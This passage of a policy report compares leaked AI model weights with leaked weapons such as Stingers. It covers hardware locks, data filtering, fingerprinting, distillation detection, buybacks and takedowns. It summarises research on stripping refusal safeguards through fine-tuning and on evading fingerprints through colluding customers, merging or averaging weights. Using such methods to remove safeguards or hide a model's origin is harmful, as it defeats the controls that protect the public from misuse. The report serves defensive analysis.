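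A stolen file is useless without the key, because modern encryption cannot be broken in any realistic amount of time. The weak point is the approved machine, which has to decrypt the weights to use them. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than 1,000 dollars of equipment could extract secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors, and could also fake the proof that Nvidia's system relies on. The manufacturers replied that their designs do not cover physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre, but not for a machine in a hostile government's laboratory or on a captured drone.

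Researchers have also tried to make models depend on particular hardware, for example by training a model to perform poorly when compressed to fit a smaller chip. Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-specific models as low in readiness. An attacker who has the working weights might also be able to undo this dependence with further training.

### Chips that enforce conditions of use

A more ambitious idea is to have the chip monitor its own use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second, secure processor. This processor could confirm to an outsider what the chip has computed, and it could refuse work that breaks an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A sealed enclosure would disable the chip if someone opened it. Rival states that distrust each other's designs could each supply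 a secure processor, and the device would lock unless the processors' outputs matched.

Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security chips are probably not good enough for this, because companies rush products to market and buyers cannot judge how secure they are. The failure of an older, much simpler limit supports their view. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that roughly halved their own speed when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia soon accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one model, and in May 2022 a mining company published a tool that removed it completely. Owners had the cards at home and a financial reason to keep trying to remove the limit.

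The number of chips an attacker must compromise depends on what he wants. To train a large model secretly he needs thousands, and to break rules on running one he needs a few. To copy a model out of the protected system he may need only one. Inspections catch the large cheat much more easily. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in every 1,000 in detail, which gives this chance of finding at least one of *n* compromised devices:

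1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is about 63 per cent for 1,000 compromised devices and 0.1 per cent for a single device. Chips that enforce rules are therefore better suited to an agreement limiting large training runs than to keeping a weight file from leaking. Once the file has leaked, its holder can also use any of the millions of older chips that don't enforce rules.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

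A developer can remove texts on subjects such as dangerous pathogens from the training data, so that the model never learns the material. This is the closest AI equivalent of supplying an Abrams tank without its special armour, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover and whoever obtains it has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

In August 2025 researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the most thorough public test of data filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training them further on biology texts. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities and added less than 1 per cent to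 the computing needed for training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Someone with the model file and the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, can therefore recover part of what the developer removed. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. In an Anthropic experiment published the same month, filtering had a more modest effect, cutting a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by about a third.

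Filtering training data suits knowledge found in a limited set of texts. It would do little to reduce a model's hacking ability, because a model finds software flaws with the same skills it uses to write and repair programs. Removing those skills would also make the model useless to programmers.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Most models learn dangerous material, and their developers then train them to refuse requests for it. Because fine-tuning can undo this, researchers have tried to make the refusal hard to remove. One method, published in 2024, simulates attacks during training. The developer repeatedly retrains a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much dangerous ability it regains, and adjusts the original so that the next attempt will regain less. The safeguards reportedly survived up to 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

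A Princeton-led team then repeated the tests with small changes to the attack and found that the protection often failed. Sometimes shuffling the training examples differently was enough to break it. In 2025 another group tested methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and undid the best of them within 16 steps of further training. Filtering lasted hundreds of times longer, probably because there was no hidden knowledge for the training to bring back.

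Barnett and colleagues put models that resist retraining in their lowest category of readiness. The 2026 test of Kimi K3 is no evidence that large published models have done better, since the model's safeguards had no visible effect even before anyone tried to remove them. A developer that intends to publish a model should assume that others will remove the safeguards. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and published after finding that the result was still weaker than its hosted o3 model. OpenAI based that decision on the model's limited ability, not on safeguards against retraining.

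### Computing power as a supply of spares

Anyone holding a stolen weight file needs chips for as long as they use the model, much as the Afghan air force needed the spare parts it lost. The chips must hold the weights in fast memory, which takes about 1.4 terabytes for a model of K3's size at half a byte per parameter.

Nvidia's B300, the chip listed for K3, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone need five chips. An operator would use a standard server with eight, which leaves about 0.9 terabytes for the conversations in progress. The table gives the minimum number of chips for other chip types, and for a version of the model compressed to a quarter of a byte per parameter.

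| Chip | Fast memory | Chips for 1.4 terabytes | Chips for 0.7 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia H100 (2022)** | 80 GB | 18 | 9 |
| **Nvidia H200 (2024)** | 141 GB | 10 | 5 |
| **Nvidia B300 (2025)** | 288 GB | 5 | 3 |
| **Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card (2025)** | 32 GB | 44 | 22 |

An eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars, more than most individuals can afford but within the means of a criminal syndicate or a government. Renting is far cheaper. At an assumed five dollars per chip per hour, eight chips cost 40 dollars an hour, or 960 dollars a day. The rental company could in principle refuse service, as an arms supplier can refuse to provide spare parts, but it would have to know what its customer was running.

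Unlike a Black Hawk, which needs Black Hawk parts, a model will run on almost any chips with enough memory, including older and smuggled ones. Computing power therefore limits how much someone can do with a model more than whether they can use it at all. Eight chips could serve a small team of hackers, but not a campaign that runs thousands of copies at once.

Compression weakens even this limit, as the last column of the table indicates. The extreme compression that Brown and colleagues tested helps a thief less here, because their method allows slow decompression, which doesn't matter for moving the file but slows the model's answers.

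A patient user can also do without most of the fast memory. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at each step, or 52 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory that delivers 600 gigabytes a second could therefore produce at most about 11 fragments of text a second (600 ÷ 52). That is about reading speed, and it is enough for someone who leaves the machine running overnight.

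Hardware is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the performance of AI chips per dollar rises by about 30 per cent a year, which halves the cost of a fixed amount of computing in under three years. Smaller models are improving even faster. In 2025 Epoch found that the best open models that fit on one gaming card match what the leading models could do a year or less earlier. A leaked large model therefore becomes cheaper to run every year, whereas a Stinger missile becomes harder to keep working as it ages.

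### Whether leaked models go out of date

Leaked weights lose commercial value as better models appear. Hardly anyone would pay for the original LLaMA today. If their danger fell the same way, a developer would need to protect each model only until its successor came out.

The model file itself does not decay, however. A model that could find a certain kind of software flaw on the day it leaked can still find it ten years later, and its holders can improve it with further training and better tools. It becomes less effective only if its targets acquire better defences. Portable missiles become less effective both for this reason and because their batteries and motors decay. By 2001 American military aircraft had decoy flares and strobe lights to mislead a Stinger's sensor, and crews could fly at night. Airliners had no such equipment, so an old missile that a military crew could probably evade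 was still dangerous to an airliner.

Software defences can improve quickly, but a patch protects only those who install it. WannaCry, for example, spread through computers that had not installed an available patch. A two-year-old AI model may be enough to attack a hospital that runs unpatched software, just as an old missile can be enough to bring down an airliner without missile defences. That would fit many hackers' preference for older models.

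Biology is the worst case because biological defences arrive slowly. If a leaked model could give real help to someone making a pathogen, it would be just as dangerous after a better model came out. A developer should therefore decide how long to guard an old model by whether defenders have caught up with what it can do, not by how it ranks against the newest release.

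## Marking and tracing leaked items

A mark can reveal who lost a leaked item but, unlike a built-in limit, does not make the item less useful to its new holder. Gunmakers have stamped serial numbers on weapons for well over a century, and AI developers are now testing similar ways to mark models.

### The UN's rules for marking guns

In December 2005, governments agreed on common rules in the United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* illicit small arms. Each new gun should carry a unique mark giving its maker, country of manufacture and serial number. The mark should be on a part the gun cannot work without, such as the frame, so that a smuggler cannot simply replace that part. An importing country should add its own mark, with the year if possible. Governments should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and import and export records for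 at least 20.

A government that finds an illicit gun can send a tracing request to the country that made or last imported it, then follow the chain of later holders. The requesting government must explain why it considers the gun illicit. A government that receives a request may withhold an answer to protect a criminal investigation, confidential information or national security, but it must give its reason.

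The rules are a political commitment and not a binding treaty, and they leave out ammunition, as Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006) points out. UN investigators could trace the mortar rounds in Darfur because Bulgaria had kept its records and chose to reply.

### How often a trace succeeds

Conflict Armament Research could identify the point of diversion in under a tenth of its cases. The group's *A Case For Tracing* measures two of the main obstacles, unanswered requests and missing records. Between 2015 and 2019 the group sent 3,087 requests to governments, companies and brokers, and received 1,238 replies (40 per cent). Seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the time. Most replies gave some but not all of the information requested, and only 26 per cent of these partial replies led to a request to someone further along the chain.

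A low response rate hinders tracing most when a weapon has changed hands several times. If each holder had an independent 40 per cent chance of replying, a trace that needed three replies would succeed about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³ = 0.064). Real replies are not independent, but the calculation shows why an import mark is useful.

In 30 per cent of attempted traces, the records no longer existed or were inaccessible, sometimes because the company that held them had closed. Of the 2,578 recovered weapons whose age Conflict Armament Research knew, 71 per cent were more than 20 years old and 64 per cent were more than 30. A government that kept its records only for the UN minimum would have discarded many that investigators needed, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires only ten years. The group recommends keeping records indefinitely, which may be the easiest improvement available because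 digital storage is cheap.

### What traces have led to

Traces have exposed unauthorised retransfers, including those by the 11 states that apparently broke their end-user certificates. Traces have also changed suppliers' behaviour. Switzerland responded to the grenade in Syria by suspending arms exports to the Emirates while it investigated, and then introduced its inspections.

Some traces lead to convictions. In January 2015 Amedy Coulibaly killed five people in and around Paris, four of them in a kosher supermarket. Investigators traced some of his guns to a Slovak company that sold deactivated weapons, and from there to Claude Hermant, a French dealer. In 2017 a court in Lille sentenced Hermant to seven years in prison for arms trafficking.

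Conflict Armament Research says that some companies have restricted exports or taken other precautions after receiving its tracing requests. Islamic State used commercial drones to drop explosives on Iraqi troops. The manufacturer blocked its drones from flying in Iraq and Syria, but it had already done so before Conflict Armament Research's request arrived. Nobody seems to have measured how much tracing reduces diversion overall.

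### A planted answer to a secret question

A thief could delete a label attached to a weight file, so developers instead look for a "fingerprint", a detectable trait in the model's behaviour or weights.

One kind of mark is a secret question to which only the marked model gives a particular answer. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) generate questions that look like ordinary requests, so that whoever is running a stolen copy cannot filter them out. For each question, they exclude the model's most likely next words, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random, which gives a sensible but uncommon answer. They then train the model to give these answers while keeping its weights close to the originals, so that its other abilities are little affected. To test a suspect model, they ask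 it the questions through its normal interface and count the matches.

An unrelated model will sometimes give a planted answer by chance, but no more than one time in three on average, because the developer chose at random among three words. If the developer asks *M* questions and requires *m* matches, then:

false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²)

This limit is 24 per cent with ten questions and six matches, which is far too high to justify an accusation, but less than one in a million with 100 questions and 60 matches.

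A developer also needs many questions because using one as evidence may reveal it, and other companies can then block it. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 questions in a model with eight billion parameters without much loss of ability. When they planted 8,192 and then trained the model further on other data, more than 60 per cent survived.

Planted answers can also survive compression. An older method, Chain & Hash, calculates each answer from the question with a fixed mathematical function, which makes it harder for a dishonest developer to invent question-and-answer pairs afterwards and claim someone else's model. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports that between 60 and 90 per cent of Chain & Hash's planted answers survived when researchers reduced the weights to eight or four bits. A developer using the method asks ten questions and needs only two matching answers to identify the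 model.

Merging, which combines the weights of several models, is more damaging to fingerprints. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports that merging erased several older fingerprints but not the paper's own, which also survived fine-tuning in every test. The paper's method spreads a coded message over many answers, so the tester can still read the message when some answers change.

### Traits a model already has

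A developer that did not mark its model before a leak can still use the model's natural traits to trace it. For example, models tend to remember text from late in their training better than text from earlier. If the developer shuffled its training data at random, a copy should remember the later texts better, but an independently trained model should not. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of this on more than 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, chance would produce such a close match at most about once in 100 million attempts.

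*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes another method, which uses a specially built prompt to bring out a model's preferences between pairs of words. It recognised 88 to 94 per cent of models that others had trained further from two well-known open models, and 88 to 97 per cent of compressed copies. It wrongly flagged at most 0.6 per cent of unrelated models. The method also worked on 70 merged models.

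According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), tests that rely on a model's answers are generally less reliable than tests on its weights, because the answers vary between attempts. But answer-based tests are the only option when the suspect model is a hosted service.

### Comparing the weights

A tester who has the weight files of both models can compare them directly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. A language model consists of dozens of layers, and the tester measures how widely the weights vary in certain parts of each one. The measurements, plotted from the first layer to the last, form a curve that keeps much of its shape when someone trains the model further. Two models with nearly the same curve probably have a common origin.

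In July 2025 an anonymous group used this method to accuse the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Qwen, a model made by its rival Alibaba. The correlation between the curves was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei denied the claim. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the correlations for unrelated models, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. The correlation is strong evidence of some relationship, but no neutral party reran the analysis during the dispute.

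Bin Adil and Aamir built a public tool for disputes over whether one model was derived from another. It combines several measurements and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's file. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. Because the sample was small, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. The tool also recognised a compressed copy of a model and estimated each parent's share of one merged model to within about 0.01.

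These methods work best on closely related models. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier methods gave high scores to models built on the same base, but often could not distinguish different-sized models in one company's series from unrelated models. This is a minor problem for tracing leaks, since a leaked copy is very closely related to the original.

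Someone with enough computing power can make the relationship between two models harder to detect. The test in *Spanner* (2026) missed two of 60 related pairs. In one of them, the developer had removed part of the original model and then trained the rest for a long time on another model's outputs.

### Proving distillation

Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because a rival trains its own weights on the original model's answers. Developers that accuse rivals of distillation mostly rely on evidence from their own servers, such as account data and internet addresses. This evidence can show who collected the answers, but not whether a particular model was trained on them.

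Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for evidence in the suspect model instead. They collect answers from several possible "teachers", the models it may have learned from, and measure how surprising the suspect finds each text, meaning how low a probability it gives to the words. They do the same with an earlier version of the suspect:

score = surprise of the earlier version − surprise of the suspect

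The teacher whose answers have become most familiar gets the highest score. The researchers infer that distillation took place if the top score exceeds the next by more than a set threshold. They tested this on small models they had distilled themselves and on seven public models whose developers had openly used answers from DeepSeek's R1. To test for false alarms, they removed the true teacher from the candidates.

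| Models tested | Distillation detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers' own, teacher used when setting the threshold** | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| **Researchers' own, teacher not used when setting the threshold** | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| **Public models distilled from R1** | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The method depends heavily on seeing the teacher's reasoning, which some models write out before they answer. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they could no longer identify R1 as the teacher of any of the public models. American developers complain most about distillation, but they usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the method works least well for them.

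Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to disputed models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, seemed to have learned from DeepSeek's R1, released two months earlier. R1 showed signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1 or from an earlier version of QwQ. One sign was its familiarity with unusual characters that o1 often uses. The researchers call these results preliminary, because real models may have learned from several others, which may also have learned from each other. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation, employs one of the researchers and helped to fund the work.

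A second team trained comparison models, some distilled and some not, to learn the signs of distillation. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) reports that this caught every distilled model without a false alarm. But the method assumes that the accuser knows some of the rival's training texts and how the rival trained its model, which a real accuser would rarely know.

A developer can watermark its model's answers by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. A model trained on enough of these answers picks up the same preference, which makes it easier to detect. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), the rate of false accusations matched the rate the researchers had chosen in advance, so an accuser could state the risk of error accurately. A rival may still be able to weaken or remove the watermark during training.

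### A different mark for each customer

A developer that installs its model on customers' machines can plant different secret questions and answers in each copy, much as an importing country adds its own stamp to a rifle. Suppose it has 20 customers and plants a different set of ten questions in each copy. If a leaked copy gives the planted answers to customer 7's questions, it came from customer 7.

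Two customers can defeat this scheme by putting every question to both their copies and answering only when the copies agree. The planted answers never appear, because no two copies share any.

Nasery and colleagues solve this by planting some of the same questions in more than one copy. Suppose the developer writes 200 questions and tosses a coin to decide whether to plant each one in each copy. Each customer's copy then has about 100, and any two copies share about 50. Those two copies agree on the shared questions, so customers can no longer hide these questions by refusing to answer when their copies disagree. The table gives the average results for larger groups of customers.

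| Customers combining copies | Planted answers they all share | How many of those an innocent customer also has |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 | 50 |
| **2** | 50 | 25 |
| **3** | 25 | 12 or 13 |
| **5** | 6 | 3 |

With five customers the evidence is too weak, because there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one of the 15 innocent customers has all six shared answers and looks just as guilty. The developer can respond by planting more questions. With 20,000 questions, or about 10,000 in each copy, even ten customers would share about 20 answers, and an innocent customer would almost never have them all.

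Nasery and colleagues think large groups of colluding customers are unlikely because running ten copies costs ten times as much as running one. That argument is weaker if the customers average their weights, since they then run only one model. *BlackCATT* (2026) reports tests of such averaging among partners who train a model together. Ordinary marks failed to identify the culprits, but marks designed to withstand averaging mostly still worked. A single customer can also try to remove the mark with further training.

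Mistral's chief executive said that a leaked copy of one of the company's models carried a watermark. He did not say whether the company used the watermark to identify the source of the leak.

### Who has reason to fear a trace

Marks are most likely to deter customers who have signed a contract and have a reputation or future access to lose. These customers have a reason to guard their copies carefully, because the mark on a leaked copy will trace back to them even if an outsider stole it. The mark does not identify the thief, and it cannot undo the leak.

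A spy who copies the developer's master file is unlikely to be traced, because that file carries no customer's mark. If the spy's government runs the model only on its own closed network, outsiders can't ask it the secret questions that would identify it. A captured rifle, by contrast, eventually reaches someone who can read its serial number.

When a developer publishes its weights, everyone downloads the same file, so Moonshot could not use a fingerprint to identify which downloader had used Kimi K3 to break into a bank. A fingerprint could still help Moonshot show that a large company was selling access to K3 without the agreement its licence requires.

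## Buyback and recovery

Tracing a weapon does not recover it. Governments have tried to buy leaked weapons back, and they have paid other governments to destroy missiles before anyone could steal them. The results depended mostly on who held the weapons.

### The CIA's Stinger buyback

After Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, the CIA worried that terrorists or hostile governments would get the Stinger missiles it had given the rebels and fire them at airliners. According to Coll's *Ghost Wars*, a history of the CIA in Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush and later President Clinton authorised a secret programme to buy back as many as possible from anyone who had them. In December 1992, Schmetzer's *CIA Buying Back Missiles It Once Gave Away* reported that the programme had been running for nearly two years, which means it began around the start of 1991. The online magazine Slate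 dates it to 1993.

Pakistan's military intelligence service made most of the purchases and earned a commission on each missile. It had also handed out the missiles during the war and, according to Slate, had kept some of them. The CIA had few alternatives because the United States had closed its Kabul embassy in January 1989 and the agency had no station in Afghanistan.

Nobody outside the government knew how many missiles there were to recover. The Los Angeles Times editorial *On Stinger Trail* complained that officials would not reveal how many they had sent and were not sure how many the rebels had fired. Slate puts the number supplied at 1,000, and Coll at 2,000 to 2,500. Many were left over because commanders hoarded them. *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023) cites a Pakistani count of only about 187 fired between September 1986 and August 1987.

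Estimates of how many Stingers were left over vary less. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) gives about 500 for 1989, Coll reports a CIA estimate of about 600 in 1996, and Kunkle gives 300 to 600 for the late 1990s. In October 2002 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that more than 200 were still missing.

The CIA paid far more for the missiles than they had originally cost. Schmetzer puts that cost at 20,000 dollars each, while the Roanoke Times summary *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994) implies about 32,000 dollars.

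| When | American price per missile | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| **Early 1990s** | $65,000, including the middleman's commission | Dawn |
| **1992** | Up to $70,000 | Schmetzer |
| **From 1993** | At least $100,000, possibly $200,000 | Slate |
| **Mid-1990s** | $80,000 to $150,000 | Coll |
| **2002** | $120,000 | Dawn |

By March 1994 Congress had reportedly authorised more than 65 million dollars over three years for the buyback. At Coll's prices, that would buy about 430 to 810 missiles, not counting commissions. No published count of recovered missiles comes near that. The Roanoke Times reported that the CIA had recovered "only a fraction" of the missiles, and a former intelligence officer told Slate that the programme was an abysmal failure.

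Coll's account is somewhat more favorable. He found that commanders were willing to sell in the mid-1990s, partly because aircraft mattered little in the civil war they were fighting. Abdul Haq, a rebel commander, had told Schmetzer in 1992 that most holders would not sell because they would lose prestige. Both men may be right, since the price had roughly doubled between 1992 and the mid-1990s.

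In September 1996 the CIA's station chief in Pakistan, Gary Schroen, flew to Kabul to ask Ahmed Shah Massoud, the Afghan defence minister and a former rebel commander, to sell any Stinger missiles he had. Schroen showed him a list of just over 2,000 missiles, and Massoud wrote down that he had received eight of them. He still had all eight, and agreed to sell them and to approach other commanders in the north. Within about a week the Taliban had driven him out of Kabul. When the CIA later asked the Taliban to sell their own Stingers, the Taliban refused because they thought they might need the missiles against Iran.

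The buying resumed after the American invasion. Dawn reported in 2002 that the US Army had paid for 26 missiles through a Pakistani tribesman. In January 2005 the Afghan government announced its own buyback, but a correspondent for Jane's Defence Weekly told RFE/RL (2005) that anyone willing to sell would have accepted the earlier American offers. By then a UN disarmament programme had collected four Stingers.

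### What a standing buyer does to the price

A buyer who will take any Stinger at any time gives owners a reason to wait for a higher price. A commander who turned down $65,000 in the early 1990s could have got $120,000 in 2002 for a missile then past its shelf life. StrategyPage and Slate both report that the CIA's offers drove up the black-market price, though the offers were probably not the only cause. Schmetzer attributed the rise to the end of American and Soviet arms supplies, which had made every missile in Afghanistan harder to replace.

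Sellers could also use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles, as Alan Kuperman, who has written a history of the Stinger programme, told Slate. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) cites black-market estimates of 5,000 to 30,000 dollars for a portable missile, so 100,000 dollars from the CIA would have paid for between three and 20 of them. Coll notes that in the mid-1990s the cash spent on Stingers rivalled the humanitarian aid Afghanistan received from the rest of the American government, and that it went to the warlords who were destroying the country's towns.

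One advantage of a high price is that terrorists have to pay it too. A UN official told Schmetzer that the Americans had to outbid everyone else, but the Sioux City Journal reported in the early 1990s that the CIA was apparently losing missiles to higher bidders.

Each Stinger the CIA bought back left one fewer in circulation, because the United States had stopped sending them and no Afghan workshop could build one. A similar offer for Kalashnikovs would have worked less well, because workshops in Pakistan could have made new rifles to sell to the buyer.

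### Missiles that governments still hold

It is much cheaper to destroy a missile while a government still has it. Schroeder's 2007 survey, *Global efforts to control MANPADS*, reports that the United States had funded the destruction of about 21,000 missiles and had promises for another 8,000, across 18 countries in total. The programme had cost less than 50 million dollars over five years and had also destroyed nearly a million small arms. Even if all the money had gone on missiles, each would have cost under 2,400 dollars to destroy. GAO puts the cost of the early work at about 200,000 dollars for 8,155 missiles, or roughly 25 dollars each, but this excludes the labour of the international peacekeepers who destroyed nearly 6,000 of them in Bosnia.

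These programmes need a willing government. Nicaragua had 2,000 old Soviet missiles, and none of its likely enemies had more than a handful of working attack aircraft. Its National Assembly still halted the destruction in late 2004 by giving itself the power to block it. In Bolivia, American intelligence officers and local officials quietly moved about 28 missiles to the United States without the Bolivian government's approval, and the next president promised to punish the officials involved. Schroeder adds that destruction programmes cannot reach the missiles that armed groups already have, which American analysts estimate at about 6,000.

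Many of those 6,000 came from Iraq, where looters emptied the depots after the 2003 invasion. The occupation authorities offered to buy the missiles back. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said the offer had met "varying degrees of success". The federation also reports that a disarmament programme in Somalia took in only two missiles.

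The recovery effort in Libya did better, although the figures are rough. American officials estimated that Muammar Gaddafi's government had imported about 20,000 portable missiles over four decades. After it fell in 2011, the United States committed about $40 million to securing Libya's weapons and sent specialists to work with the new authorities. By early 2012 they had accounted for about 5,000 missiles. That is a quarter of the imports but probably a larger share of what was left, because NATO air strikes had hit many depots and Libyan soldiers had already fired some. UN investigators later found Libyan missiles in other countries, including Mali.

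The American teams in Libya started within months and could at least work with a government. In Afghanistan, the buying began about two years after the Soviet withdrawal, when nobody controlled the countryside. The Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market* reported in January 1992 that American and rebel sources agreed large-scale recovery would have to wait until a government controlled it. The Taliban eventually formed such a government but kept their Stingers.

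### Lost and damaged equipment

An army can also lose track of equipment it still owns. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2014 report by the Pentagon's inspector general on US Army equipment in Afghanistan. Between 2006 and 2010, the Army listed 174,247 items, worth $429.5 million, as unaccounted for. By 30 May 2014, it had recovered 40,690 of them, or 23 per cent of the items but 44 per cent of the value.

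The recovered items were therefore worth about 4,700 dollars each on average, and the missing ones about 1,800 dollars. Soldiers probably looked harder for expensive items, which are also more likely to have a serial number and a named person responsible for them. The figures do not show how many of the missing items had reached the Taliban. Some were probably in the wrong depot or had been shipped home in the wrong container. The Army had closed 309 forward bases in Afghanistan since 2010, which probably made equipment harder to track.

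Damaged weapons need guarding too, because an adversary can learn from a broken guidance system. Ukraine sends damaged Javelin launch units and AIM-9X air-to-air missiles to American contractors, who repair them or destroy their military features. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Demilitarization of Damaged and Destroyed Defense Articles* (2025) examined how well the Pentagon managed this work. The end-user's promises still apply to damaged weapons, so the State Department must agree in writing before anyone hands one to a contractor, and the contractor should give assurances about its use and security.

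Across these cases, recovery worked best when the holder had no further use for the weapon and answered to someone who wanted it gone. Both conditions held in Bosnia, but neither held for the Taliban. Massoud had little use for his eight Stingers and needed the money. In every case, recovery was worth something because the holder no longer had the missile after handing it over.

### Buying back a file

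A weight file lacks that property. If *n* missiles are loose and a government buys one:

missiles still loose = *n* − 1

If *n* people have copies of a file and the developer buys one of the copies:

copies still loose = *n*

Someone who sells model weights back to the developer can keep a copy and sell it to someone else, and the developer cannot check whether he has deleted it. A standing offer would be worse, because anyone with one copy could make ten more overnight and have friends sell them to the developer. When the CIA bought back Stinger missiles, it could at least refuse to pay twice for the same serial number.

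Hackers who steal data often demand money to delete it, and some companies pay, which is very close to a buyback. In 2024 Change Healthcare, an American medical claims processor, paid about 22 million dollars, and a second group then demanded more money for the same data. PowerSchool, which stores records for schools, paid after a theft in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed the hackers deleting the files. In May 2025 someone used the data to extort individual school districts. When British police and their partners took over the servers of LockBit, a large ransomware group, in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid.

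Even fairly honest sellers would not solve the problem. Suppose 20 people have copies of a leaked model, the developer pays all of them, and each has a 90 per cent chance of really deleting the file. The chance that no copy survives is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

One surviving copy is enough to start again. In Afghanistan, getting back 18 Stingers out of 20 would have been a triumph.

Paying the thief might make sense in the first hours after a theft, when one person has the only stolen copy and mainly wants money. The developer would still have to trust the thief to delete the copy. A reward for information that leads to an arrest seems a better use of the money because it does not require that trust.

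### Takedown notices

Developers can instead ask websites to remove copies. Under American copyright law, a site that hosts other people's files generally avoids liability if it promptly removes infringing material when the copyright owner sends a notice. The person who posted the file can object, and the site may then restore it unless the owner sues.

After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice about a script that downloaded the weights. GitHub removed the script, but the weights stayed on BitTorrent. By then people were already using the model, and a programmer named Georgi Gerganov had released software, about a week after the leak, that ran the smallest version on a laptop. When a Mistral model leaked, the company's chief executive instead left the copy online and jokingly suggested that the person who had posted it should credit Mistral.

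A later leak of program code showed that these notices can remove lawful material. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a software update. The leak contained no weights, but people copied the code to GitHub within hours. TechCrunch reported that GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories, or project folders, in response to Anthropic's notice. Many were lawful copies of material that Anthropic had published on purpose. The company said it had not meant to go so far and limited the notice to one repository and 96 copies of it, so about 8,000 of the removals had been mistakes.

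The 97 repositories that stayed down were only the copies that GitHub could see and Anthropic could identify. Other copies had gone to other sites and private drives, and one developer had used AI tools to rewrite the program in a different language, a version that a copyright notice may not cover. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many copies remain from either the LLaMA leak or the Claude Code leak.

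Copyright may not protect model weights, because American law protects works by human authors and an algorithm sets the numbers in a weight file. A host that took this view could ignore a takedown notice, though most large companies would probably rather remove the file than argue in court.

Takedowns still make a leaked file harder to find, and this probably matters more for very large models. The leaked LLaMA files were small enough for thousands of hobbyists to store and share. Far fewer people will store a 1.5-terabyte file and share it with strangers for free. If the major hosting sites refused to carry a leaked model of that size, casual users would struggle to get it, but a foreign intelligence service would not.

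### Recalls that work

A developer can recall a hosted model completely, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026, because customers never had a copy. A supplier can also completely recall a file from a customer's device if it controls the device. In July 2009 Amazon discovered that a publisher had sold Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without holding the rights. It remotely deleted the books from customers' Kindles and refunded the money. Readers were furious, partly because of which books were deleted, and Amazon apologised.

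A company that puts a model in a phone or a car could remove it through a software update. This works only if the device is online and its owner has not already copied the model file off it. Lawful owners may also reasonably object to a supplier being able to change a product they have paid for.

### Making possession illegal

A government can combine a buyback with a ban. After a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania in 1996, Australia outlawed most semi-automatic rifles and bought about 650,000 guns from their owners. Unlike the Afghan commanders, Australian owners could not hold out for a better price, because keeping the gun had become a crime. Import controls also made a surrendered gun hard to replace.

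Governments already ban possession of some files, notably images of child sexual abuse. These bans have largely driven the material off mainstream websites but have not eliminated it. In 2025 the British government proposed a similar ban for AI tools, with up to five years in prison for possessing one designed to generate such images. The case for that ban is unusually clear because the tool has no lawful use. Banning a general model such as Kimi K3, which has many lawful uses, would make criminals of the hospitals and security teams that run it.

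Police would also have trouble finding the file. A stolen missile is hard to explain away, but a weight file on a home computer looks like any other large file, and its owner can encrypt it. A ban would mostly affect companies, which have auditors, employees who might report them and something to lose. That could be useful, since companies run most of the hardware that large models need, but it would do little about criminal gangs.

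### Repairing what the model could attack

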